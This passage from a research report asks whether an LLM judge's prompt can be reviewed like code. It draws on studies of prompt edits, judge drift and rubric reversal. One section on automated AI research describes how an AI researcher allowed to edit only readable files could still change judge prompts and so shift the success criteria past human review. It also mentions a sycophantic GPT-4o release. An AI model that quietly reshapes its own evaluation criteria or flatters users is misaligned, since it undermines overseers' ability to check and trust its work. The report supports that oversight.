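# Whether the prompt of an LLM-based judge counts as reviewable code

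## What an LLM judge is and what reviewing its prompt would mean

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, often the output of another language model, such as a chatbot's answer or a summary. A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. A developer turns one into a judge by writing instructions in ordinary language, for example to read a question and an answer and score the answer from 0 to 4. The instructions usually include a rubric, which gives the grading criteria and the scale. The model writes a reply, and software extracts a label or a score from it.

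The judge prompt is the full text sent to the judge, including the item to be graded. Its template is usually stored in a repository alongside the source code, where anyone on the team can read it. But the verdict comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can currently read a grading rule from them. This raises the question of whether a team can treat an edit to the template like a code change, which a colleague reads, approves and merges.

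LLM judges became common because open-ended answers are hard to grade any other way. A program can't check whether an explanation is clear, and human graders are slow. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the practice to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two chatbot evaluation projects that Zheng and colleagues described in 2023. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, adds that models as strong as GPT-4 made detailed machine grading feasible at about that time. Norman and colleagues call judges the dominant way to evaluate language models and point to hundreds of documented production systems that use them. They tested 21 models from nine providers as judges.

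### One judge call, step by step

One short example is the scoring prompt, labelled v1, in the appendix to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026). The paper studies companies that use a judge to score a chatbot's conversations and need to know, when the scores fall, whether the chatbot got worse or the judge changed. The prompt's fixed instructions, about forty words long, tell the model to act as a strict evaluator and give the answer a whole number from 0 (worst) to 4 (best) on each criterion in a list. The model must reply only with an object in JSON, a standard machine-readable format, that pairs each criterion's name with its score. The template has three blanks, for the list of criteria, the user's question and the chatbot's answer.

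Li's main dataset is HelpSteer2, a public collection of chatbot answers with human ratings. The criteria are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the printed prompt does not define any of them.

Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th item, which is a question together with an answer. A judge run is then four functions in a row:

$$p_i = T(x_i), \qquad r_i \sim M_v(p_i), \qquad s_i = P(r_i), \qquad S = A(s_1, \dots, s_n).$$

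$T$ fills the template to produce the judge prompt $p_i$. $M_v$ is the model, where $v$ marks the judge version, meaning one fixed set of weights. The sign $\sim$ means that the software samples the reply using the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations, so the same prompt can yield different replies. $P$ parses the reply $r_i$ into scores, and $A$ combines the scores of many items. For a single item, the judge is the composition $J_v = P \circ M_v \circ T$.

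| Step | In the v1 example | Kind of part |
|---|---|---|
| $T$, template | Inserts the criteria, question and answer into the English text | Ordinary code |
| $M_v$, model | Writes a reply, normally five names with five numbers | Trained weights |
| $P$, parser | Reads the JSON and rescales 0–4 to 0–1 | Ordinary code |
| $A$, aggregation | Pools scores by topic and criterion and compares the means with a bar | Ordinary code |

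Suppose a user asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn, and a chatbot replies with three accurate sentences. $T$ pastes both into the template. A reader who has the template and the item can write out the exact prompt without running anything. The prompt goes to the model, in Li's case a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li estimates that such a call costs about 0.16 US cents, which partly explains why LLM judges are so common. Suppose the model returns 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. $P$ turns these into 0.75, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.5. $A$ files the five numbers with those of other factual questions, and the monitor gathers evidence on whether the mean of any such pool has dropped more than 0.05 below a level fixed from earlier data.

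If a programmer raises the allowance from 0.05 to 0.10, a colleague can tell from the code that alarms will become rarer. If the programmer instead deletes the word "strict" from the first line of v1, the colleague can say exactly how $p_i$ changes but can only guess how $s_i$ does. Scores may go up a little or stay the same. A reviewer can read the whole template, but it is an open question how much they can learn from it about the model's output.

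The 2 for verbosity, for example, is ambiguous. The name of the criterion suggests that a long answer should get a high number, but the worst-to-best scale suggests that an answer of the right length should. The prompt doesn't specify which, so the interpretation depends on the model's weights. Li also ran v1, with the same instructions, on a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Across 600 answers, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.23 for verbosity. Li attributes the low figure to the cheaper model, which can barely judge verbosity. The models could also have interpreted "verbosity" differently, and the correlations alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

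A defender of prompts could fairly reply that v1 is a thin rubric and that a better one would leave less to the weights. Chen and colleagues define a rubric as a set of criteria that are stated in natural language, organised, divided into independent units, and designed so that different graders get the same result. They distinguish holistic rubrics, such as MT-Bench, which yield one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which break everything down into yes-or-no items. V1 is analytic in form because it scores five dimensions separately, but a bare name like "coherence" hardly counts as a stated criterion. Some of what a reader cannot foresee about v1 therefore comes from thin drafting, which more writing could fix. How much would remain after the best possible drafting is an empirical question.

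V1 is an example of pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one answer on a scale. The other common arrangement is pairwise judging, in which the item is a question and two answers, the label is "first", "second" or "tie", and the aggregation step usually counts wins. Norman and colleagues used pairwise data from MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons for which human experts had also picked a winner. Pairwise judging also requires code that sets which answer comes first in the template. Because a judge can favour an answer for its place in the prompt, Norman and colleagues sent pairs in both orders when they tested for consistency and bias.

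The ordinary code is worth reviewing too. When Li rescored the HelpSteer2 answers with a stricter prompt, the provider's content filter blocked three of the 1,498, and Li's pipeline kept the old scores for those three. Three items hardly matter, but a similar rule could matter a good deal in another dataset, and a reviewer would have to read the code to find it because it isn't in the prompt.

### What code review does

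In code review, a second programmer reads a change before it takes effect. The reviewer works out what the change will do, compares that with what it ought to do, and looks for defects. In the 1970s, groups did this in long meetings, going through a program line by line. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied the lighter form that replaced it, in which the author posts a change in a web or desktop tool and colleagues comment on it. They watched 17 Microsoft developers at work, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers.

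Of the programmers, 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors such as a wrong condition. Another 29% concerned tidier code. Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to the difficulty of understanding changes. Programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review. Reviewers who did not understand a change read the author's description, tried to run the code, or went to the author's desk.

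It would be unfair to hold a judge prompt to a standard that code does not meet, since code reviewers also miss things, and they run programs as well as reading them. But what they miss in code is different in kind. If a reviewer overlooks a wrong operator, the error is on the page, and a more patient colleague with more context could have found it. A reviewer can approve deleting the word "strict" from a judge prompt, and then see the scores jump, without having overlooked anything on the page.

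In this report, a text is reviewable code if a competent reader who knows the language can work out from it what it will do and what an edit will change. Reviewers don't have to succeed every time or read quickly, and the definition doesn't depend on the older dispute about whether a prompt is a program. The opposite is an opaque learned component, whose behaviour comes from trained weights, so people can find out what it does only by running it.

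An edit by Li offers a test of the definition. The stricter prompt just mentioned, v2-strict, keeps the scale, output format and blanks of v1. Li made the evaluator "exacting" and "skeptical" and added three rules: keep 4 for flawless work, penalise every fault you notice, and choose the lower score when torn between two. Any competent reviewer who received this edit as a change request would predict lower scores. With the same model and the same answers, the mean fell on four of the five criteria, by between 0.04 and 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. On verbosity it rose by 0.025, which Li regards as close to noise.

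So the reviewer gets the direction right on four counts out of five, which is good enough for many purposes. But Li's monitor allows a drop of only 0.05, and a reviewer can't tell from reading the two prompts whether the edit will cause a drop of 0.04 or 0.15. A drop of 0.15 could set off an alarm even though the chatbot has not changed.

### Why the classification matters

Whether a judge's prompt counts as reviewable code matters more in automated AI research, where language models do a growing share of the work of building language models, than it does when judges only produce scores for a dashboard. In the dashboard case, a team could just test its prompts occasionally. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes teams of Claude-based agents that propose ideas, run experiments, analyse the results, and share findings and code with one another. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks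 from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They worry mainly about volume, arguing that there may be too much AI output for anyone to read long before it becomes too hard for experts to follow.

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) describes how the range of things that machines can alter has also widened. For decades, automatic improvement meant searching for better weights while people kept the architecture, data, objective and code mostly fixed. The search now extends to all of these.

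One response is to let automated researchers change only what people can read. They could then edit code, configuration files and documents, but not model weights, and a human would see each change as a readable diff. The closest developed version of this idea is Segerie and Gédéon's *Constructability*, which they also call "AI safety via pull request". (A pull request is a packaged change that its author submits for review.) In their scheme, language models write an AI system in plain code and improve it one pull request at a time. People and automated checks review and test the whole codebase before anyone deploys it. Segerie and Gédéon apply the rule to the AI system being built. In automated research, it would also cover the experiments around that system and the judges that grade them.

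They argue for feasibility from cases like Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020. Over the period they examine, it gained more than 700 Elo points in playing strength while its code stayed about the same length. Their own prototype, a flower recogniser assembled from small networks with readable roles, is less encouraging. It reached 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for an ordinary small network.

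Related proposals differ in what they would count as readable. *Towards Transparent Machine Learning* (2019) sketches learning systems that represent and modify source code, so that learning produces a program. Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, wants AI systems to export what they know as formally verified code. A person would write a formal specification of what the code should do, and a proof that the code meets it would replace much of the reading. v1 would fail this requirement, since nobody has a formal specification of a helpful answer. The pull-request version is more permissive, and it is unclear whether a judge prompt would qualify under it.

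A judge prompt seems to fit such a scheme well. Li's two prompts are plain English in a Python source file, each with a version label, and the program stops with an error if someone requests a version that does not exist. A change to them would show up in review like any other. If files of this kind count as readable artifacts, an automated researcher may edit them, and a human may approve the edit after reading it. But the edit changes $J_v$, the whole composition, whose middle part is what the rule was meant to keep machines from altering out of sight. A machine that may not edit any weights can still change the output they produce by changing the prompt. When the judge's scores decide which experiments count as successes, editing the prompt amounts to changing the criteria for success.

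Even genuinely readable code can mislead a reviewer. A commenter on *Constructability* cited the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and concluded that guarding fully against malicious code requires guarding against every bug. However, the trick in an underhanded program is still somewhere in its text.

Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question the people responsible for a piece of research, without AI help, and to halt the work if those people cannot explain it. They would require deep understanding of architecture, design and "implementation behavior", familiarity with the key findings, and only limited understanding of model internals and the root causes of model behaviour, because nobody in the industry has more. A judge prompt could be classed as either implementation or model behaviour. If it is classed as implementation,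 the team must explain why v2-strict lowers helpfulness by 0.15 and complexity by 0.04, which may be impossible. If the auditors class it as model behaviour, the team would have to explain very little about it, even though the prompt may decide the result of the experiment.

If a team wrongly treats the prompt as code, reviewers will sign off on edits whose effects no one has foreseen, and their approval will look like oversight. Wrongly assuming that the prompt can only be tested makes every corrected typo wait for a full round of tests. It also gives up a useful check, since a person can read a rubric and object that it rewards the wrong thing, which nobody can do with a model's weights alone.

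### Four questions

The working definition is too coarse to apply to a judge as a single question, so we split it into four. For each one, we change one input to $P \circ M_v \circ T$ and hold the others fixed.

1. Does the wording fix the verdict? Take two templates that request the same thing in different words. If the text works like code, they should give the same labels, apart from the variation that appears when someone sends one prompt twice. A programmer who renames a variable expects the program to behave as before.

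2. Can a reader foresee the effect of an edit? Here the new template requests something different, as v2-strict does, and the verdicts ought to move. The test is whether a reviewer can say beforehand which way, on which criteria and roughly how far.

3. Are there rules at work that the text does not state? Leave the template alone and alter the item in a way that the rubric gives no reason to care about, for instance by swapping the order of two answers or padding one of them. If the label changes, the judge is applying a criterion that no reader of the prompt could have found, however carefully the author drafted it.

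4. Does the same text keep the same meaning over time? Template and item stay as they are, and the judge runs again, or the version $v$ changes. Most teams reach their judge through a provider's API, an interface to a model on the provider's own machines, and Li points out that the provider can replace that model without notice. The file in the repository would then be identical to the letter, with no change for anyone to review.

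## The dispute over whether a prompt is a program

Software developers disagree about whether a prompt is a program. The two sides argue mainly about what a text specifies and who can check it, which bears directly on whether a team can review a judge prompt. Settling the dispute would not by itself answer that question, because programmers do write programs that nobody understands.

### Reasons to call a prompt a program

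*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a general definition of a program as a collection of specifications that may take variable inputs and that a computing device can execute or interpret. A prompt fits if it accepts variable inputs and a model interprets it, inside a larger piece of software, to do something or produce output. Li's v1 fits because software fills it in for each item, whereas a single request typed into a chatbot doesn't, since nobody reuses it on new inputs.

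This definition leaves out readers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who helped popularise the idea of programming in English, uses "program" just as broadly. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he divides software into three eras. In Software 1.0, people write explicit code. In Software 2.0, they collect data and train networks, and the weights are the program. In Software 3.0, they write prompts, which a language model interprets. In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy calls language models a new kind of computer that people program in English. A judge contains all three kinds of software. Because Karpathy counts weights as a program, calling something a program in his sense does not tell us whether a person can read it.

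Some developers also handle prompts much as they handle code. Of the 20 developers Liang and colleagues interviewed, seven kept prompt versions in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to source code, and three had revised prompts after a code review.

In *The New Code*, a conference talk he gave while working on alignment research at OpenAI, Grove (2025) goes further and ranks the written specification above the code. When people ask a model for a program, they usually keep the generated code and delete the prompt. Grove compares this to shredding the source code and carefully storing the binary, the machine instructions compiled from it. His example of good practice is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. It is a set of plain text files that legal, policy and product staff can read and edit alongside the engineers. A judge prompt has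 the same advantage. A doctor who doesn't know Python can read a rubric for medical answers and object that it ignores drug interactions.

Grove admits that prose can't remove every ambiguity, so each clause of the Model Spec has an identifier that links it to a file of difficult test prompts. He also describes OpenAI's release of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users absurdly. Because the Model Spec already opposed flattery, everyone could agree that the behaviour was a bug. This is a good argument for writing specifications, but it doesn't support the idea that people can learn a model's behaviour by reading one, since the model flattered users while the clause was already in place. A judge prompt influences behaviour more directly than the Model Spec does, because the model receives it with every item, but it can still be an excellent description of how a judge should behave without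 reliably predicting how it will.

### Reasons to resist the name

The classic objection is decades older than language models. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) argued that formal notation makes programming easier, contrary to those who blame it for the difficulty. Manipulating formal text requires following only a few simple rules, which exclude much of the nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He thought that what people call the naturalness of their native language is mostly the ease of saying things whose nonsense isn't obvious. He also praised the newer programming languages of his time because many silly mistakes now produced error messages instead of wrong answers.

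Prompts rarely produce error messages. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour et al., 2024), a study of edits to prompts in public software projects, describes a prompt that asked for chapters of a meaningful length, "not short", and later added "Keep it short!". A model given this prompt will still write chapters, and the user may never notice the conflict. Code with contradictory limits may also run, but a reader can work out from the code which limit applies.

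Dijkstra also had an answer to the argument that more people can read English. Commenting on programming languages made to look like plain English, he warned that a checker who understands the problem but not programming will be misled by the familiar words, and will probably be satisfied on recognising the problem. The doctor could make this mistake if she reads "penalise unsafe advice", recognises a concern she shares, and approves. She would have learned that the rubric addresses the right subject, but not which answers will lose points. Grove's wider readership helps a team choose its criteria but doesn't help much with predicting scores.

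Dijkstra expected natural-language programming to fail, and he looks wrong about that, since models now do useful work from instructions full of ambiguity. But a more capable model doesn't make the instructions less ambiguous.

A newer objection concerns randomness. In a passage in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, recalls that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, but says he can't store a prompt in Git and count on the same behaviour each time.

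A prompt is hard to review because reviewers can't work out from its text how the judge will behave. Randomness in the scores matters in practice, but it isn't the cause of this difficulty. If a line of code picks a score of 3 or 4 by a fair coin toss, its output varies from run to run, yet a reviewer can state the probability of each score and the long-run average. If a team configures its judge so that the same prompt always yields the same scores, the reviewer still can't derive those scores from the text.

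Joshi and Fowler (2025), in *Conversation*, doubt Grove's view for another reason. Joshi holds that a first specification is "at best a hypothesis", because programmers find out what they want while they write and run the code. Grove's advice to test behaviour against the specification partly answers this objection. But if the author learns what the rubric should contain only by looking at scores, a reviewer who sees the rubric without the scores lacks much of what persuaded the author.

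### Nobody reads the compiler either

The best argument for treating prompts as code is that nobody reads everything that ordinary code depends on. A reviewer approves a line of Python without inspecting the interpreter that runs it, the libraries it calls or the design of the processor. On this view, a prompt can be reviewable even if nobody reads the model's weights. Karpathy describes the model as an interpreter, which suggests the same comparison. Grove compares a specification to source code that a compiler can translate for several kinds of processor.

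The natural reply is that a programming language has a definition, which limits what a correct compiler or interpreter may do. In Python, `-7 // 2` divides and rounds down, so the result is −4. A reader who expected −3 can look up the rule, which holds in every Python program, without knowing how the interpreter does the division. If an interpreter returned −3, its developers would agree that it had a bug. A reviewer of a judge prompt can look up "penalise" in a dictionary, but no reference work specifies how many points to deduct.

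However, the definitions do not cover every case. In C, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined behaviour, meaning the language standard places no requirement on the result. A programmer may write the test `x + 1 < x` to catch this overflow, but a compiler may delete the test because the standard allows it to assume that overflow never happens.

In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. Some settings let the compiler regroup sums, so the same source can yield different totals. Compilers also have bugs, which a reviewer cannot see by reading the source.

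*But LLMs are not deterministic!* similarly argues that computers already contain a good deal of non-determinism in hardware and software. Engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts by using clear specifications, tests and error handling, and they can do the same with language models. A defender could add that people write programming language standards mostly in English, and that committees have to rule on what some sentences mean.

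All of this refutes the claim that a code reviewer can always derive what a program will do, but programs and prompts still differ. The C standard identifies many of the operations it leaves undefined, so programmers can avoid them and tools can search for them. The rounding difference above is in the sixteenth decimal place, and mathematicians can put limits on such errors in advance. Bugs count as bugs because they depart from the language's definition. If two compilers produce different behavior for a program that stays within what the language defines, at least one of them is wrong. When Li's two models gave verbosity scores that barely agreed, nobody could conclude that at least one was wrong, because v1 doesn't determine the right score.

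An English prompt does rule out some outputs. A judge that answers v1 with a paragraph of prose has clearly broken the instruction to reply in JSON, and a judge that gives blank answers a 4 for helpfulness has misapplied the scale. But English usually leaves open the choice between neighbouring scores, such as a 2 and a 3. In most programs, undefined cases are rare and a careful programmer avoids them, whereas a judge has to choose between neighbouring scores for almost every item.

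Whether a reviewer can predict a system's behavior from its text matters more than whether that text is code or English. In the line `if is_spam(message): delete(message)`, `is_spam` calls a trained network. A reviewer can follow both branches but can't tell which messages will take which branch. The reviewer of a judge prompt has the same problem, except that the learned component produces the result the team built the system to get.

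### A word limit in code and in English

Suppose a team finds that its judge gives padded answers high marks for helpfulness. One programmer proposes a line of Python, to run after the parser has read the scores and before it rescales them from 0–4 to 0–1:

`if len(answer.split()) > 500: score -= 1`

A colleague would rather add a sentence to the prompt: "Penalise answers that are too long."

A reviewer can learn a lot from the Python without running it. Any answer over 500 words loses exactly one point, whether it has 501 words or 5,000. `split()` cuts the text at spaces and line breaks, so a long answer in Chinese, which is written without spaces, may count as only a few words and avoid the penalty. The code also has a defect, because an answer that already has a score of 0 drops to −1, which the parser turns into −0.25, below the bottom of the scale.

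The effect on the average is just as easy to derive. If a share $q$ of the answers exceeds 500 words, the mean helpfulness score falls by $q$ points on the 0-to-4 scale, which after rescaling is

$$\Delta = -\frac{q}{4}.$$

Li's monitor allows a drop of 0.05, and the new line causes a drop of exactly that size when $q = 0.2$. Anyone with a list of answer lengths can therefore check, without calling a model, whether the edit alone will exceed the limit.

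A reviewer can predict from the English sentence that some very long answers will score lower. The sentence doesn't specify where "too long" begins or how many points a long answer loses. Because v1 collects all five scores in one reply, the sentence may also lower the correctness or coherence scores, which nobody intended. The team has to run the judge to find out whether the mean moves by 0.01 or 0.10.

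Still, the English sentence is the better rule in one respect. If a user asks for a 1,000-word essay and gets 900 words, the Python line takes off a point, which is absurd. Most human readers would understand the sentence to allow a long answer when the question calls for one.

A third option is to write the exact rule in English: "Subtract 1 point from helpfulness if the answer has more than 500 words."

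| | Python line | Exact rule in English | "Too long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty starts at | 501 words, split at spaces | 501 words, as the model counts them | Not stated |
| Size of the penalty | 1 point | 1 point, if the model complies | Not stated |
| A 900-word essay, as requested | Loses a point | Should lose a point | Probably loses nothing |
| A 600-word answer keeps its full score | A defect in the software | The model made a mistake | Nobody can tell from the text |

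The exact rule removes most of the vagueness, and a wrong result now counts as an error. But the reviewer still doesn't know how often the model will count correctly, and the team can find out only by trying it. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between whether a prompt specifies the task adequately and whether the output is any good. The exact rule specifies the task adequately, which "too long" does not, but the output may still be wrong.

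Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, advises against asking a model to calculate anything that a program can calculate deterministically. By that advice, the team should count the words in code. If it doesn't want to penalize essays that users asked for, the template can insert the count into the prompt so that the model only has to decide whether the length suits the question.

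This points to a limit on the advice to write more precise rubrics. The criteria that people can state as exactly as the Python line are often ones that Python could apply, and teams use judges because most of what they care about can't be stated that exactly. Some criteria fall in between. "Give 1 point if the answer tells the user to see a doctor" is nearly exact, yet no simple program could recognise every way of saying it. The yes-or-no items that Chen and colleagues call atomic rubrics are meant to be criteria of this kind.

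### How people write, change and check prompts

The evidence on everyday practice is mostly about prompts in general, with only a little about judges. The most detailed evidence comes from Liang and colleagues' 45-minute interviews with 20 developers, 17 of whom had their latest prompt open at the time. The median participant had programmed for 8.5 years and written 10 prompt programs. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels into themes, and kept recruiting after new interviews had stopped adding themes. They then sent the findings to the participants and one outside expert, and the nine people who replied broadly agreed.

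Programmers build a mental model of code by exploring it or asking colleagues. All 20 participants built their mental model of a prompt by running it and looking at outputs or metrics. Eleven said they weren't always confident in that model, and one said they never had been and probably never would be. Their beliefs also conflicted. Nine put worked examples in their prompts to get better results, while three thought examples make a model copy them too closely. One developer asked for explanations a sixth grader could understand and got long-winded ones. After the developer added to the prompt that sixth graders don't really like reading, the explanations became shorter "for some reason".

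Liang and colleagues conclude that even people who have written dozens of prompts lack reliable mental models, and that reading alone is insufficient. The first conclusion rests on few people. Only two of the five participants who had written 30 or more prompts are among the eleven who voiced doubts, and the one who had written more than 100 is not. Nobody tested whether the developers could predict the effect of an edit, so the interviews measure confidence rather than accuracy. They do show that experienced developers rely on running a prompt, and they give no sign that anyone had learned to work without doing so.

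Six of the participants used a model to score outputs. One estimated that about 10% of test failures occurred only because the model had scored the output wrongly.

Tafreshipour and colleagues studied how developers change prompts after writing them. They took Python projects on GitHub with at least 50 stars, 10 contributors and six months of activity, and traced the prompts through each project's history up to August 2024. They found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 repositories. Two of the researchers sorted the edits by type and counted 1,463 separate changes. Additions made up 30.1% of these, changes of meaning 25.5%, rephrasings that kept the meaning 17.4%, removals 8.8% and formatting 7.9%. The rest were mostly spelling corrections, new placeholders and reordering. The categories are somewhat imprecise, since the two researchers' labels overlapped by only 65% on average in a trial round.

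Most edits to the content concerned specific instructions and constraints, and about half of those were additions. Developers almost never changed the basic task. A typical edit therefore adds a constraint, such as "Penalise answers that are too long", to a prompt that already works. Several developers said in interviews that such additions can make a model stop following older instructions, which a reviewer who reads only the added line would have no reason to expect.

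Developers seldom explained these edits. Of 931 commits (saved sets of changes), 204, or 21.9%, mentioned the prompt change in the accompanying message. Of those messages, 142 were along the lines of "Update prompts", and only 62 gave any detail. Some developers may have explained their edits elsewhere, such as in a pull request discussion. But Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers who don't understand a change turn to the author's description. A prompt edit needs a description more than most code changes do, because a reviewer can often work out why someone changed a condition in code but can't tell from a prompt that someone added "be concise" after seeing forty rambling answers.

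Reading does catch some defects. Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to flag prompt edits that might contradict the rest of the prompt, checked the 205 it flagged, and confirmed 15. In one, the developer had changed the requested size of code chunks from 400 lines to 150, but left a line at the end that still asked for the next 400. Any attentive reviewer would spot this. Fifteen is probably an undercount because the researchers checked only the flagged edits, but outright contradictions still seem to be a small part of what can go wrong.

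Running the prompts was much harder. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to compare model output before and after documented prompt changes in 101 projects, but found usable tests or example inputs in only seven. In most of these projects, an outsider could not find enough material to test even one edit, whereas Grove wants test prompts for every clause.

*Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests similar informality, based on a May 2025 survey of 74 software professionals, mainly in Germany, Brazil and Sweden. More than 85% refined their prompts at least sometimes, and 68% stopped when the output seemed good enough. Only 11% regularly reused prompts, and 46% never did. However, these respondents mostly used prompts for coding help, and many such prompts are the one-off requests that Liang and colleagues exclude from their definition. A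 judge template runs thousands of times, and one hopes that the people who write it take more care.

The contents of a prompt also make it difficult to review. In *The Prompt Triangle*, Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026) describe prompts as hybrids of requirements and solutions. In their scheme, a prompt for a coding assistant can specify what the software should do and how well, suggest a general approach, and dictate particular implementation details. They plan an experiment with 30 developers to study how this mixture changes during a session and whether it predicts code quality. So far they have published the protocol but no results, so the scheme is a proposal.

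It fits judge prompts rather well, though. Li's v2-strict contains both a requirement, that the evaluation be exacting, and a method for meeting it, which is to pick the lower score when unsure between two. Liang and colleagues point out that in ordinary development the requirements exist outside the code. A reviewer of the Python word limit can compare it with a separate request to stop rewarding padding, and notice that the line also punishes essays that users asked for. The instruction "penalise answers that are too long" is both the request and its implementation, so a reviewer can agree with it but has nothing to check it against unless the team also supplies example answers with the scores they should get.

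De Martino and colleagues want developers to apply code review, versioning and regression testing to prompts anyway. Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. Their agenda comes from a workshop discussion among six participants, so it isn't a consensus of the field, but they rightly point out that nobody has defined what counts as a regression when the output varies without any edit to the prompt. Fowler notes that structural engineers build in tolerances for what they can't measure, and Li's allowance of 0.05 is such a tolerance. A team has to choose a number like this before it can say that an edit has broken the judge.

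The choice matters even for edits that look trivial. About a third (470) of the 1,463 changes in the study by Tafreshipour and colleagues were rephrasings, formatting changes, spelling corrections or reorderings, which were not meant to ask the model for anything new. A reviewer who confirms that the meaning has not changed will probably approve such an edit without asking for a test.

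## How far the wording of the prompt fixes the verdict

Experiments from 2026 report that an LLM judge can give the same verdict on an answer after a criterion in its prompt is reversed, and a different verdict after the criterion is only rephrased. In these cases, the text of the prompt did not fix the verdict as code fixes an output. A reviewer of such a prompt may therefore approve an edit that does nothing, or a rewording that changes verdicts when nobody asked for that.

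### Reversing the criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge follows a reversed criterion. It uses HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, each with criteria that clinicians wrote for it. The judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives a conversation, a chatbot's reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply satisfies the criterion.

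One study sampled 1,000 conversations with replies from two chatbots, Gemma and Llama, and had another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite, leaving the conversation and reply unchanged. The verdict flipped in 16.8% of the Gemma pairs and 32.2% of the Llama pairs. On the face of it, a team could reverse every criterion in its rubric and most of its verdicts would stay the same.

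The breakdown makes the result less clear. In 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs, the judge returned "not satisfied" both times, and whether that is a mistake depends on how Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. If the original is "tells the user to see a doctor today" and the reversal is "tells the user that there is no need to see a doctor", a reply that only discusses diet fails both, so two negative verdicts are correct. If the reversal is instead "does not tell the user to see a doctor today", the reply must satisfy exactly one of the two criteria, so one verdict is wrong. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the new criteria reversed the meaning of the old ones, but a reply can fail two criteria with opposite meanings. The clear errors are the pairs in which the judge returned "satisfied" twice, which make up only 0.8% of the Gemma pairs and 3.1% of the Llama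 pairs.

Their experiment on answers avoids this problem. For each of 500 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one reply meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge got both replies right in 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each reply. It got both wrong in 17.8% and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Overall, it returned "satisfied" for 59% of the replies meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so its verdict depends only weakly on the reply.

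Part of the 17.8% is probably noise. Some of it may come from the replies, since a 7B model can fail to violate a criterion on request and a manual check may miss some of those failures. Bagaria and colleagues also ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in the output, and they don't report how often repeated runs agreed.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the conversation or the reply. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the hit rates for the two verdicts so that always guessing the same verdict scores 0.5, ranged from 0.80 to 0.88 depending on which chatbot had written the replies. They worry that the rubric's phrasing influences the verdict independently of the reply, but acknowledge a simpler explanation, that some criteria are harder to meet than others. A teacher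 can likewise predict from an exam question alone that most of the class will get it wrong, even when the marking is fair.

The classifier successfully forecasts verdicts from text because it was trained on tens of thousands of criteria together with their outcomes. A reviewer with long experience of one judge and one chatbot might learn to do the same, but would then be forecasting from past results rather than working out the verdict from what the words mean.

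All of this concerns one small judge, and stronger judges may follow a reversed criterion much more reliably. Li's strict prompt offers a little evidence that stronger judges respond to instructions, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave lower scores on most criteria when instructed to be exacting. But asking a judge to be stricter is a much easier test than reversing its criteria. A team can test reversal on its own judge with little effort by writing strict negations of a few dozen criteria and counting how many verdicts flip.

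### Changing only the phrasing

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested how much the wording of an instruction changes the verdicts of 25 judges on 880 items. They took the items from public, human-labelled datasets and wrote five short instruction templates for each of four tasks. Every judge received each item under two of its task's templates. One template for checking facts reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another reads "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The statement that follows is byte-for-byte the same under both, so any difference between the verdicts must come from the instruction or from chance.

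Let $P$ be the set of prompt pairs for a task and $j(p)$ the label that judge $j$ returns for prompt $p$. The agreement score is the share of pairs with equal labels:

$$\mathrm{JSS} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,p')\in P}\delta\big(j(p),j(p')\big),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The score takes no account of whether the labels are right. A judge that is wrong about every item, in the same way under both wordings, gets a perfect 1.

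Judges also sometimes change their verdict when they receive the identical prompt again, so imperfect agreement alone does not show that the wording matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore sent the prompts a second time, unchanged, and subtracted the repeat agreement:

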